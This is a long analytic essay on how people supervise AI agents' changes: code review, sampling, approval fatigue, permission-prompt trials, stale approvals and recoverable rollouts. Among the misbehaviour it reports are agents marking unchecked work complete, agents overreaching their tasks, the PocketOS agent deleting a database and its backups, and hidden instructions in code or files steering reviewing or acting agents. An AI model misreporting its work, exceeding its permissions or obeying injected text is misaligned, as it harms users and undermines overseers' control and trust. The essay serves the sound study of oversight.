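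Other reports describe a broader tightening. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, and that Amazon had removed a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from the later one. She also cites CNBC's report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that for 90 days two people would have to review each change to about 335 critical systems, and engineers would have to document the change in an approval tool. This report and Amazon's denial could both be true, since a rule that covers every change to a critical system does not single out engineers who use AI.

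Both reported rules would increase the demand for reviewers. If every change needs two reviews instead of one, two people who can each do 12 reviews a day can clear only 12 changes a day between them instead of 24. Requiring senior approval would direct the work to a smaller group. Amazon had also cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* reports that several engineers blamed the layoffs for a rise in urgent incidents, while Amazon disputes that the cuts made disruptions more frequent.

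Adding reviewers also doesn't help with changes that skip review. According to internal documents that NDTV describes, an outage on 5 March led to the loss of 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process. Preventing a repeat would require a system that blocks unapproved changes from being deployed.

### The case for ending human code review

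Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* (June 2026) that organisations should stop requiring people to review most changes, because human review of agent-written code creates a bottleneck and gives little protection. An agent can produce hundreds of lines of plausible code with a subtle error in them. A person reading a list of edits is unlikely to find it, and tends to approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and a change often waits more than a day for useful feedback.

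Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review the changes. It could read the whole project and its history, run the tests, and repair faults as soon as it found them. He also argues that human review was never very good at finding deep errors, and cites research at Microsoft in which reviewers mostly commented on style and minor improvements. He suggests that agents could also serve the other purposes of review, for example by writing explanations that help developers learn about each other's work.

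Despite his paper's title, Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and code that a named person must be legally responsible for. The shop already works somewhat like this, since its gate sends the owner only 40 of 400 changes a day. That is still more than three times what the owner can handle, so the proposal would help only if the gate treated far fewer changes as high-risk.

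Monperrus bases his view of agents' abilities partly on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems in which a solution succeeds if it passes the project's tests. The shop's four harmful changes each day also pass the tests, so an agent's success on SWE-bench does not show that it would catch them as a reviewer. Monperrus also cites studies in which models wrote review comments about as good as those of trained humans, but he did not test what happens when human reviewers are removed. The stable revert rate that He and colleagues found gives his argument some support, but humans still reviewed most changes at the company they studied.

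The agent that writes the code and the agent that reviews it may also share blind spots. Suppose, as an invented example, that two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful changes. Together they miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if they always miss the same ones. Monperrus recognises this danger and recommends using several different models, with specialised ones for security. He also accepts that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, and that nobody has a complete defence against this.

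Monperrus reserves for humans changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given. The more serious objection for an owner is that an agent unaware of a requirement, such as the owner's promise to a supplier, has no reason to refer the change to a human.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review cannot replace human understanding of the system until those who would remove humans show that it is adequate. They also cite research that linked greater participation in code review to fewer defects after release. They are concerned with companies that use AI to build more advanced AI, where an undetected flaw could do serious harm. Their demand for proof is harder to justify for a shop's product descriptions. These replies are good reasons to keep some careful human review, but they don't justify giving every change a three-minute review, which may well provide as little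 protection as Monperrus expects.

### Slowing production to review capacity

The owner could also limit the agents to as many changes as a person can review. For example, the shop could forbid them to propose new changes while five are waiting. He et al. recommend that companies plan review capacity as carefully as production, set targets for how much humans review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

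Suppose the agents send the owner 10 changes a day instead of 40, dropping the rest at random, and the shop holds each change until the owner decides. The average delay is then half a day. On average, 0.75 of the 10 changes are harmful. The owner examines all 10 and, as before, recognises 60% of the harmful ones and blocks them, so 0.3 a day get through. Before the cut, 3 harmful changes a day reached the owner's queue and about 2.7 went unstopped. Slowing down therefore prevents about 2.4 harmful changes a day.

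Slowing down also means the shop misses out on nearly 28 harmless changes a day, or between 11 and 12 for each harmful one prevented. On these totals alone, it is worthwhile when an average harmful change costs more than about 12 times what an average harmless one earns. That may be true of changes to the checkout, but probably not of changes to product descriptions. Most of the benefit in this example comes from making fewer changes, and little of it from reviewing them better.

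Less is lost if the agents drop their least valuable proposals first. More is lost if the half-day delay makes the remaining changes less useful, as it would for a price change meant to match a competitor's afternoon sale. Agents could also get around a limit on the number of changes by combining ten small ones into a single request, which would leave the owner with fewer decisions to make but just as much to read.

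### Sampling changes after acceptance

Sampling lets the agents work at full speed. The shop accepts changes automatically, and the owner reviews a random selection afterwards. If a share *p* of all changes is harmful and the owner examines *n* of them, recognising every harmful one, the chance of finding at least one is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

In the shop, 4 of every 400 changes are harmful, so *p* is 1%. A day's 12 reviews then have an 11% chance of including a harmful change. To reach a 95% chance, the owner needs a sample of 299, which takes about 25 days. An owner who recognises only 60% of harmful changes needs a sample of 498, which takes nearly six weeks.

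During those 25 days the agents make about 10,000 changes, including about 100 harmful ones. The sample of 299 contains about three of these, and the other 97 or so remain in force. The owner can therefore use the sample to estimate roughly how often the agents make harmful changes, but not to stop the harm from changes outside it. The estimate is also imprecise, because finding three harmful changes in 299 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 3%.

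Sampling is much better at revealing a sudden deterioration. If a faulty update made 10% of the agents' changes harmful, an owner who reviewed 12 changes a day would have a 72% chance of finding at least one harmful change on the first day, and 92% by the end of the second. The owner could then pause the agents or send more of their work for prior approval. This only works if the owner decides beforehand which findings will trigger a pause, because a single harmful change is not unusual at the ordinary rate of 1%.

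The owner will find more problems by reviewing mostly risky changes, but the results will overstate how common harm is among all changes. Keeping part of the sample random avoids this. Bodkin and colleagues recommend the same mixture for their proposed *comprehension audit*, which samples pieces of work and tests whether the people responsible understand what they accepted. The audit uses the same arithmetic.

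In this audit, independent experts choose a piece of work and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting at short notice, which might last up to 90 minutes. The people responsible must explain how the work is designed, what it does and why they made their main decisions. They may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers. No one has to know everything, but each important part must have at least one person who can answer for it. After a failure, the organisation has to pause any release that depends on the work until the problem is fixed. After repeated failures, the team can lose its permission to release anything and have to roll back earlier releases.

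If the people responsible would fail an audit on 25% of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. The audits can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding but could easily miss an isolated case. They also test people's understanding rather than the changes themselves, so a team could understand its work perfectly and still have accepted a harmful change.

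Bodkin and colleagues designed the audit for leading AI companies and have not yet tried it in one. Much of its cost is the expert auditors, whom a shop could not afford. But the owner could use one of the day's 12 reviews to try to explain, without an agent's help, how a recently changed part of the shop works, and stop further changes to that part if the explanation fails.

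## What an approver notices when almost every request is harmless

In the shop example, the owner recognises 60% of the harmful changes they examine. That number is invented and probably too high for someone who approves one request after another. The *catch rate* is the share of harmful changes a reviewer blocks out of those they see. It depends on how hard the harm is to see, how often it occurs, how long the reviewer has been reviewing and what else they trust to find it. *Approval fatigue*, the decline in attention from approving many requests, nearly all harmless, is only part of the problem.

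### Three reasons people miss things

Psychologists studied all of this long before there were AI agents, in people who watched radar screens, X-ray images and cockpit instruments.

People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when both are equally visible. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping pictures of other objects, much as an airport screener looks for a weapon in a bag. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. People who seldom find anything give up each search sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

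At present, 3 of the 40 changes in the owner's queue (7.5%) are harmful. If the agents improve until only 1 in 100 is harmful, the shop will be safer overall, but because of the *rarity effect*, the owner will probably miss a larger share of the harmful changes that remain.

Attention also declines with time. To study why radar operators missed submarines, Norman Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face, one small step a second, for two hours. In each half hour, the pointer made about 1,800 movements, and watchers had to press a key for the 12 that were double steps. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in the later ones. Rest breaks prevented much of this decline. They would help less with the rarity effect, which doesn't depend on being tired.

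The third mechanism is trust in a machine that is usually right. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) review the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. *Complacency* means checking an automated system less closely than its failures warrant, usually because other work competes for attention. *Automation bias* means letting the system's output replace one's own judgment, by following wrong advice or by missing a problem because no alarm sounded.

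In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. They noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about 80% when it varied. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that experts make these errors as well as novices, and that practice and instructions are not enough to prevent them. Every change in the shop owner's queue, including any harmful one, has passed the automated tests, so knowing that a change passed is a bad reason for the owner to relax, though a natural one.

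### Drug alerts that doctors override

For decades, hospitals have used prescribing software that can warn busy doctors to reconsider an order because the patient is allergic to the drug or because it interacts with another one. A review by Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. A later review by Poly and colleagues (2020) found almost the same range.

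A doctor who overrides most alerts may still be careful. Poly and colleagues also collected judgments of the overrides, and the share judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% across studies. A doctor who dismisses a warning about an interaction the patient has tolerated for years is right to do so. But if nearly all alerts are like that, the doctor gets into the habit of dismissing them, and the rare important one looks the same as the rest. To tell a sensible doctor from an inattentive one, someone has to know which alerts mattered as well as how many were overridden.

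### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. The figure shows little by itself, for the same reason as with the drug alerts. The company's August 2026 trial is more informative because the experimenters knew which request was dangerous.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no harmful effect.

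The testers blocked the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier behind auto mode, judging the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Both therefore blocked the same 137 commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
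| Human blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Human approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The middle column is the relevant one for an owner who reviews whatever an automated check lets through. The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands. If humans and the classifier made their mistakes independently, humans would have blocked 13.6% of these, or about 16. They blocked 6, or 5%. Adding the human after the classifier therefore raises the overall catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, rather than to the 90.5% expected if the mistakes were independent. Presumably people often missed the same commands as the classifier because those commands looked ordinary.

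Six is a small number, but the 95% confidence interval for the human catch rate on these commands runs from about 2% to 11%, which is still below 13.6%. That interval treats the 116 misses as separate cases, and Anthropic's post does not give the number of different commands in the trial. If there were only a few, most of the misses could be copies of one or two commands, and the uncertainty would be greater. On the other hand, the testers were not reviewing commands that a classifier had already approved. An owner who knew that a classifier had approved a change might be even less suspicious of it.

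The testers also got worse as they went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like Mackworth's decline, although the testers who had seen 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure, because even fresh testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands. An owner who took a break every 20 prompts would therefore still approve most of them.

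### How far to trust the trial

Anthropic ran the trial on its own product and published the results in the post announcing auto mode as the default. The gap is so large that it is hard to explain by a small bias in the analysis, but several features of the design probably made the humans look worse than a careful owner would look.

The testers didn't own the systems they were working on, had nothing to lose if something broke, and were there to complete a coding task. The experimenters also didn't ask any group to review each command carefully, or show any group only five prompts instead of dozens. So the trial measures what people do when prompts interrupt other work, but doesn't show what they could do if reviewing commands were their main task.

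The dangerous commands were also clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier that looks for destructive actions. The classifier had earlier missed 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and independent researchers found a far higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests. The post also doesn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked during the trial, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

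No outside group appears to have repeated the trial. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep a system safe, but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He asked for independent confirmation of the post's separate claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files.

Two academic experiments suggest that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 7 of 18 actions exceed the agent's task, and people who had to approve or refuse each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that did. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) made half of all requests violate the user's instructions, and people with an ordinary approval prompt blocked 45%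 of the violations. Both rates are much higher than in Anthropic's trial, as the rarity effect would predict. But the tasks also differed, and people in both experiments had nothing to do except approve or refuse.

For the shop, the trial's catch rate covers both examining a change and recognising that it is harmful, because a tester who approved without reading counts as a miss. An owner who clicked through all 40 changes like the average tester would block an average of about 0.4 of the 3 harmful ones each day, or about 0.15 at the rate for long sessions. The owner in the original example, who carefully examines only 12 changes, recognises an average of 0.54. That comparison depends on the invented 60% recognition rate, but it shows how an owner who goes through every change can stop fewer harmful ones than an owner who examines some of them carefully.

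### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference does not necessarily mean that people judge plans better or that owners should review plans.

The two percentages don't establish this, because a rejection rate depends on how many proposals are bad as well as on how well people judge them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of plans are faulty and users judge them very well, rejecting 90% of the faulty plans and only 5% of the sound ones. They would reject 39% overall. Users who judge plans poorly would reject about the same share if 10% of plans were faulty and they caught half of those, but also rejected 38% of the sound plans because they preferred a different approach.

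Plans are also easier to dispute than commands. There are many reasonable ways to build a discount page, and a user who rejects a plan may just want a different one. A user has little reason to dispute a command that lists the files in a folder. If 99% of commands are harmless and wanted, a perfect reviewer would reject only 1% of them.

The rates are also hard to compare because one plan may lead to dozens of commands. If a user rejects 3% of requests at random, a session with 50 requests has a 78% chance of at least one rejection. Per session, users might push back on commands as often as on plans.

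There are still good reasons to expect people to do better with plans. The user sees a plan before the work starts, while still thinking about the goal, and it describes what the agent intends to do instead of showing a line of code. Testing this would require repeating the trial with a dangerous step in a plan. Even if people do better, approving a plan protects the owner only if the agent follows it.

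### How people supervise agents in practice

Many users stop answering prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 Anthropic study, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The share of turns (the agent's work between one user message and the next) in which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

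Experienced users may have learned to supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong instead of approving actions in advance. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favourable reading, emphasising that these users don't intervene much more often. Some of the increase may also reflect a change of method, since users who have turned off the prompts have to interrupt the agent to refuse an action. Neither figure shows how much harm the interruptions prevented, and the people who persist for 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start.

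Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered questions about permissions: 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed and 20.6% said they approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If that is true, developers may catch obviously destructive requests on their own machines more often than the testers did, but people are poor judges of their own inattention.

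Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, looked more closely at what supervision consists of. They interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers put much of their effort in before the agent started, by writing instructions, restricting what it could do and drafting a plan with it. They rarely watched it work. This may be because they gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. Most of their checking came afterwards, and they relied on four shortcuts:

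- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit."

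Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. That seems fair, but in the shop the second shortcut would approve every harmful change that reaches the owner, because all of them have passed the tests. The third favours changes that look ordinary, and automated checks also tend to miss harmful changes of that kind. Shortcuts like these could be why the humans in Anthropic's trial added so little to the classifier.

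Some developers were much stricter. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Others let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that nobody would depend on. Both approaches are sensible, as long as the owner knows whether each change is to a prototype or to code that others rely on.

### Asking fewer questions

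If people miss harmful requests because there are too many harmless ones, an obvious remedy is to ask less often. Yan's experiment tests this by comparing people who were asked to approve every action, people who saw only the actions a model had not already allowed, and people who wrote rules in advance. Of the 18 actions in the simulated day, 7 were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. Those who wrote rules set one each for spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private data, and chose whether the agent should go ahead, ask or never act in each case.

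| Arrangement | Average prompts per person | Overreach among the prompts | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 39% | 59.6% |
| A model filters first | 10.0 | 70% | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 52% | 39.6% |

The model's filter removed eight harmless prompts and kept all seven that mattered, so overreach went from rare to usual among the prompts people saw. People also spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8, but they blocked no more of the overreach than before.

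This experiment doesn't refute the rarity effect. A session of 18 actions is too short to exhaust anyone, and overreach was already common for the group that saw everything. Many people may also have wanted what the agent offered. At least 84% in every group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, while only about 21% of the group asked to approve every action let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling. But the experiment shows that giving people fewer requests to review isn't enough if they have no clearer idea of what to refuse.

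Rules written in advance did worse, mainly because people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent then asked, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each request individually. Some of this gap arises because the count excludes people who chose "never", but that can't explain why the group blocked less overall. Writing the rules may have made people feel already protected, though the experiment did not test this. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable.

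Another possibility is to ask fewer but larger questions, at well-chosen points. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat this as a problem of saving time. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in step 3 of a 30-step task, and all the later steps depend on it. If the user checks only at the end, 28 steps have to be redone. If the user checks after every tenth step, only 8 have to be redone, but the user checks three times instead of once. Their model places the checks to minimise the total expected time, including the time to find and correct the mistake and redo the work.

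In a test of the model, 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Checks at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. But in earlier interviews, one person said they would rather do the task alone than check each of the agent's steps.

These results are about agents that fail often, and about mistakes that spoil the user's immediate task. A shop owner who supervises reliable agents will instead find nothing wrong at most checks. Zhou and colleagues' main results concern time and preference, so they don't show whether people at a well-timed check would notice a rare harmful change that left the task looking complete.

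### Planting test cases

An owner can make harmful requests less rare in the queue by adding test examples. Airport X-ray software does this by inserting images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags, then showing screeners whether they caught them. In later laboratory work by Wolfe's group, people missed fewer rare targets when their searches included short bursts of frequent targets with feedback.

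In the shop, a test change would go through the same queue as the others, but the system would prevent it from ever taking effect. Adding five tests a day would raise the harmful share of the queue from 3 in 40 to 8 in 45, or from 7.5% to 18%. The tests would also take up reviewing time. If the owner examines 12 changes a day at random, more than one of them would be a test on average.

Even one test a day would let the owner measure their catch rate, which no approval statistic provides. The estimate would be rough at first. An owner who caught 12 of 20 tests over a month of working days could conclude only that the true rate was probably between 36% and 81%, but that would be enough to rule out a rate as low as the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers.

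If the tests are cruder than real mistakes, the owner will learn to spot the tests and the measured rate will be too high. The owner can't write the tests alone, because they would recognise their own. More frequent targets also make people more likely to report one when they are unsure, so the owner will block more harmless changes. The evidence for this remedy comes from people searching images for objects such as tools, which are either there or not, but a harmful price change may look wrong only to someone who remembers a promise to a supplier.

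### Evidence that the agent did not prepare

Sometimes an attentive approver still can't tell that a request is harmful, because the request doesn't include the information that would show it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

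Hossain and colleagues studied a subtler case, in which every part of the request is acceptable and only its history makes it harmful. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note then cause the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. When the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor, the recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, so an approver could not detect the problem even by reading the prompt carefully.

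Researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and divided the volunteers among four kinds of prompt. The simplest briefly described the action. The second added the action's exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them to explain what the action would do, for example by stating that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

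| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked facts and combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the facts. Arranging the facts better may also have helped, but the adjusted difference between the last two prompts was 7.9 percentage points, and the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 20 points to an increase of about 4. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests under each of these two prompts.

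The better prompts also made people refuse more harmless requests. That is worthwhile when half of all requests are harmful, but it may not be when few are. If the same rates applied to 1,000 requests of which 10 were harmful, switching from the plainest prompt to the best would stop about 3 more harmful requests and block about 58 more harmless ones. Reviewing them would also take about twice as long. The real figures would differ, since people behave differently when harm is rare.

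In the third and fourth prompts, the facts came from a separate program that recorded what the agent did and ignored the agent's own account. The experiment did not compare this record with a history written by the agent, so it can't show how much the record's independence mattered. Independence may matter because agents' claims are often unsupported. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar, 2026) examined 45 real coding sessions and found 322 items that agents had marked as complete after editing code. For 186 of them (57.8%), the agent had run no test or other check between the edit and the claim. The work may still have been correct, but an owner who relied on the word "complete" would have had no evidence that it was.

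An independent record also has gaps. In a separate test without human reviewers, the program behind the fourth prompt detected 89.2% of 120 violations. An owner who had come to rely on its statements would have trouble noticing the rest, much as the volunteers in the flight simulator missed most failures of a system whose reliability stayed constant.

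## Whether a change can be stopped or undone in time

An owner who recognises a harmful change still has to act before the damage is complete. The shop example assumes the owner manages this for half of the harmful changes they recognise. In practice, that share depends on how fast the harm grows compared with the owner's response and how much of it anyone can undo.

### The time budget

To stop a live change, the owner has to detect that something is wrong, understand what is causing it, decide what to do and carry out the decision. All four steps have to fit into the time before the harm is complete:

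**detection + understanding + decision + execution < time until the harm is complete**

Suppose the shop pays £30 each for kettles and normally sells them for £45. Its records still show an older, lower cost, so when a pricing agent cuts the price to £20, the change passes the test meant to prevent sales below cost. Customers buy 200 kettles an hour, and the shop loses £10 on each. Its stock of 1,000 sells out in five hours, after which restoring the price would not prevent any of the loss.

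| Step | Owner checks the sales figures | An alarm reports unusual sales |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 90 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Understanding | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Decision | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Execution | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total | 150 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Kettles sold at the wrong price | 500 | About 217 |
| Loss | £5,000 | About £2,170 |

An owner who relied on the sales figures but decided instantly would save only about £330. The alarm saves about £2,830, because detection takes up more than half of the total. It only has to detect that kettles are selling unusually fast, not that the price is wrong.

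The owner could also take the kettles off sale as soon as the alarm sounds and investigate afterwards. If the price is wrong, stopping 30 minutes earlier prevents 100 bad sales and saves £1,000. If the price is right and kettles are popular that day, the pause loses 100 good sales at £15 profit each, or £1,500, unless the customers come back. On these numbers, pausing first pays only if more than 60% of alarms are genuine.

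Without an alarm, the owner notices a wrong price only when they next look. Suppose the owner does the day's 120 minutes of reviewing in one session and notices the price as soon as the session starts. The other three steps take an hour, so the session has to begin within four hours of the change to save any kettles. If changes happen evenly around the clock, the session begins soon enough for only 4/24 of them, or 17%. Three 40-minute sessions, eight hours apart, would raise the share to 50% without adding review time.

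Correcting the price does not undo the sales already made, so the owner also has a deadline for cancelling them. If the warehouse ships each order four hours after the customer places it, an owner who corrects the price after 150 minutes may still be able to cancel all 500 orders, though this would annoy the customers. Once an order ships, the shop would have to persuade the customer to return an underpriced kettle.

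Some harm happens too quickly for the owner to step in. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted a database and its backups with one request, and the trading firm Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour. To prevent harm like this, the owner has to decide before the agent acts.

### Approvals that go out of date

Prior approval may not remove the deadline, because the owner judges the facts at the time of approval and the agent may not act until hours or days later. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *evaluation-execution gap*.

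In their example, an AI agent that handles insurance claims is allowed to approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review. It approves a claim for $4,800. Before the money goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, an amount that requires a senior employee's approval. The agent's approval was valid when given, but it no longer justifies the payment.

Careful human review can go out of date in the same way. In another of their examples, an agent prepares an insurance policy for a commercial property worth $8.2 million. It reduces three recorded departures from the insurer's guidelines to "one material issue", and a junior underwriter who lacks the authority approves the policy from that summary. A senior underwriter then examines all three departures and properly approves the policy, but an inspector reports a fourth departure before it takes effect. A system that only checks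 whether an approval exists would still issue the policy.

The remedy is to recheck permission at the moment of action. The system records every fact, rule and authority that the decision relied on. If any of these changes, the permission to act lapses, and it stays lapsed even if the old value returns. Only the program that carries out the action holds the necessary credentials, and immediately before acting it confirms that the permission is still valid. There must be no gap between this check and the action in which new information could arrive.

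Suppose the shop owner approves a discount on Monday, to start on Saturday, because a competitor has announced a sale. A simple check on Saturday could confirm that the price is still above cost, but it would not detect that the competitor had cancelled its sale unless the system had recorded that sale as the reason for the approval.

Bhadane and colleagues tested their design on 42 cases they had scripted themselves, with no live agent. In 15 of them, an approval became invalid after it was given. The system identified all 15 and held back 14 of the actions. In the remaining case, the facts changed after the action had gone out but before it had taken full effect, so someone had to compensate for it afterwards. A comparison system identified none, because it was designed never to recheck approvals. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler system might detect many of the same problems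 by reapplying its current rules just before acting. Because the cases were scripted, the test shows that the design behaves as specified, but not how often approvals go out of date in real work.

Rechecking also raised the number of actions that went to a human from 5 of 43 to 14 of 43, a serious burden for a shop owner who already has more changes than they can review. The system can limit the extra work by tracking only relevant facts. In five further cases full of irrelevant events, a version that treated every new event as relevant needlessly cancelled five permissions, while the more selective version cancelled none. But if the record omits a fact that mattered, an outdated approval stays in force.

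Long delays make all of this worse. If the facts behind an approval have a 5% chance of changing each day, an approval the agent uses after half a day has about a 2.5% chance of being out of date. After five days, the chance is 23%. A proposal can also go out of date while it waits in the owner's queue, because it describes the facts as they were when the agent made it.

### Deciding which changes can run without the owner

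Since the owner can't always act in time, it would help to know which changes can safely take effect without them. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) proposes using measurements to decide this. Wang and Qi work at Uniphore, a company whose platform repairs its own AI agents. The platform reads records of an agent's past work, proposes a change, has an automated *verifier* evaluate it, and puts it into use. For example, if an airline's agent has been cancelling bookings without asking, the platform might add "confirm before any cancellation" to the agent's instructions.

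*Verifier strength* measures how well the verifier's verdicts agree with those of a trusted reference. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement. If A is the number of good results the verifier passes, B the bad results it rejects, C the bad results it passes and D the good results it rejects, then:

**strength = (A × B − C × D) / √((A + C)(A + D)(B + C)(B + D))**

Strength is more informative than accuracy because a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0. A gate that accepted all 400 of the shop's daily changes would be right 99% of the time, because only 4 are harmful, but its strength would be 0. In one test, a language model acting as verifier passed 30 of 38 good results and rejected 38 of 42 bad ones, which gives a strength of 0.70. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.36 to 1.00, because all of the model's mistakes came from three tasks that the agent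 had attempted several times.

*Recoverability* measures how easily the platform can undo a bad change. It has three parts:

- The *need for re-approval* depends on whether the platform kept the old version. If it did, it can simply put that version back. If it didn't, it has to generate an undo, and the verifier that accepted the mistake has to approve it.
- *Restoration fidelity* is the share of test tasks that turn out the same after the undo as they did before the change.
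- *Blast radius* is the share of test tasks whose outcome differed while the change was live. Even a perfect rollback cannot recover these, because users have already received those outcomes.

Wang and Qi allow a change to run unattended only if the platform has kept the old version and someone has measured the verifier's strength and found it high enough. Otherwise, the platform blocks the change and records the reason, so that a person can see what is waiting. Both conditions are necessary because even a strong verifier makes occasional errors, which would be permanent without the old version, and with a weak verifier the platform would keep accepting bad changes and reversing them.

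On Uniphore's platform, this rule lets edits to instructions, tools and skills run unattended. Changes to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, need human approval. The platform keeps the old weights, but it relies on a language model to evaluate the new ones, and that evaluation can fail without anyone noticing.

One of the company's own gates had been failing without reporting an error. It used a language model to score sets of training examples for diversity, with instructions to mark down any set that a few tasks dominated. The version in use returned a score of 0.250 in all 40 test runs, however lopsided the examples were. The company had assumed the gate was working because it always returned a score. Of 37 configurations, 9 gave a constant score at every level of imbalance, and all 9 used the smallest of three models. That model also ran 33 of the 37 configurations,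 so the count alone is weak evidence that the model was at fault, but both larger models gave scores that varied with the imbalance when they received identical inputs.

To detect this failure, one can remove the information the gate should be judging and see whether the score changes. The test took only 40 calls to the model here. Replacing the general instruction with a numerical limit solved the problem in every case tested. A shop owner could run a similar check by submitting changes that differ only in how bad their prices are.

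### What the experiments show about undoing a change

Wang and Qi also expected weaker verifiers to choose worse changes, but their tests with simulated airline customers did not confirm this. They created verifiers of different strengths by randomly reversing some of the reference's verdicts, then used each to choose among eight versions of an agent. The agent chosen with a verifier of almost zero strength solved 6.7 percentage points fewer test tasks than the one chosen with a perfect verifier, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). A second set of tests, with retail customers, showed no trend.

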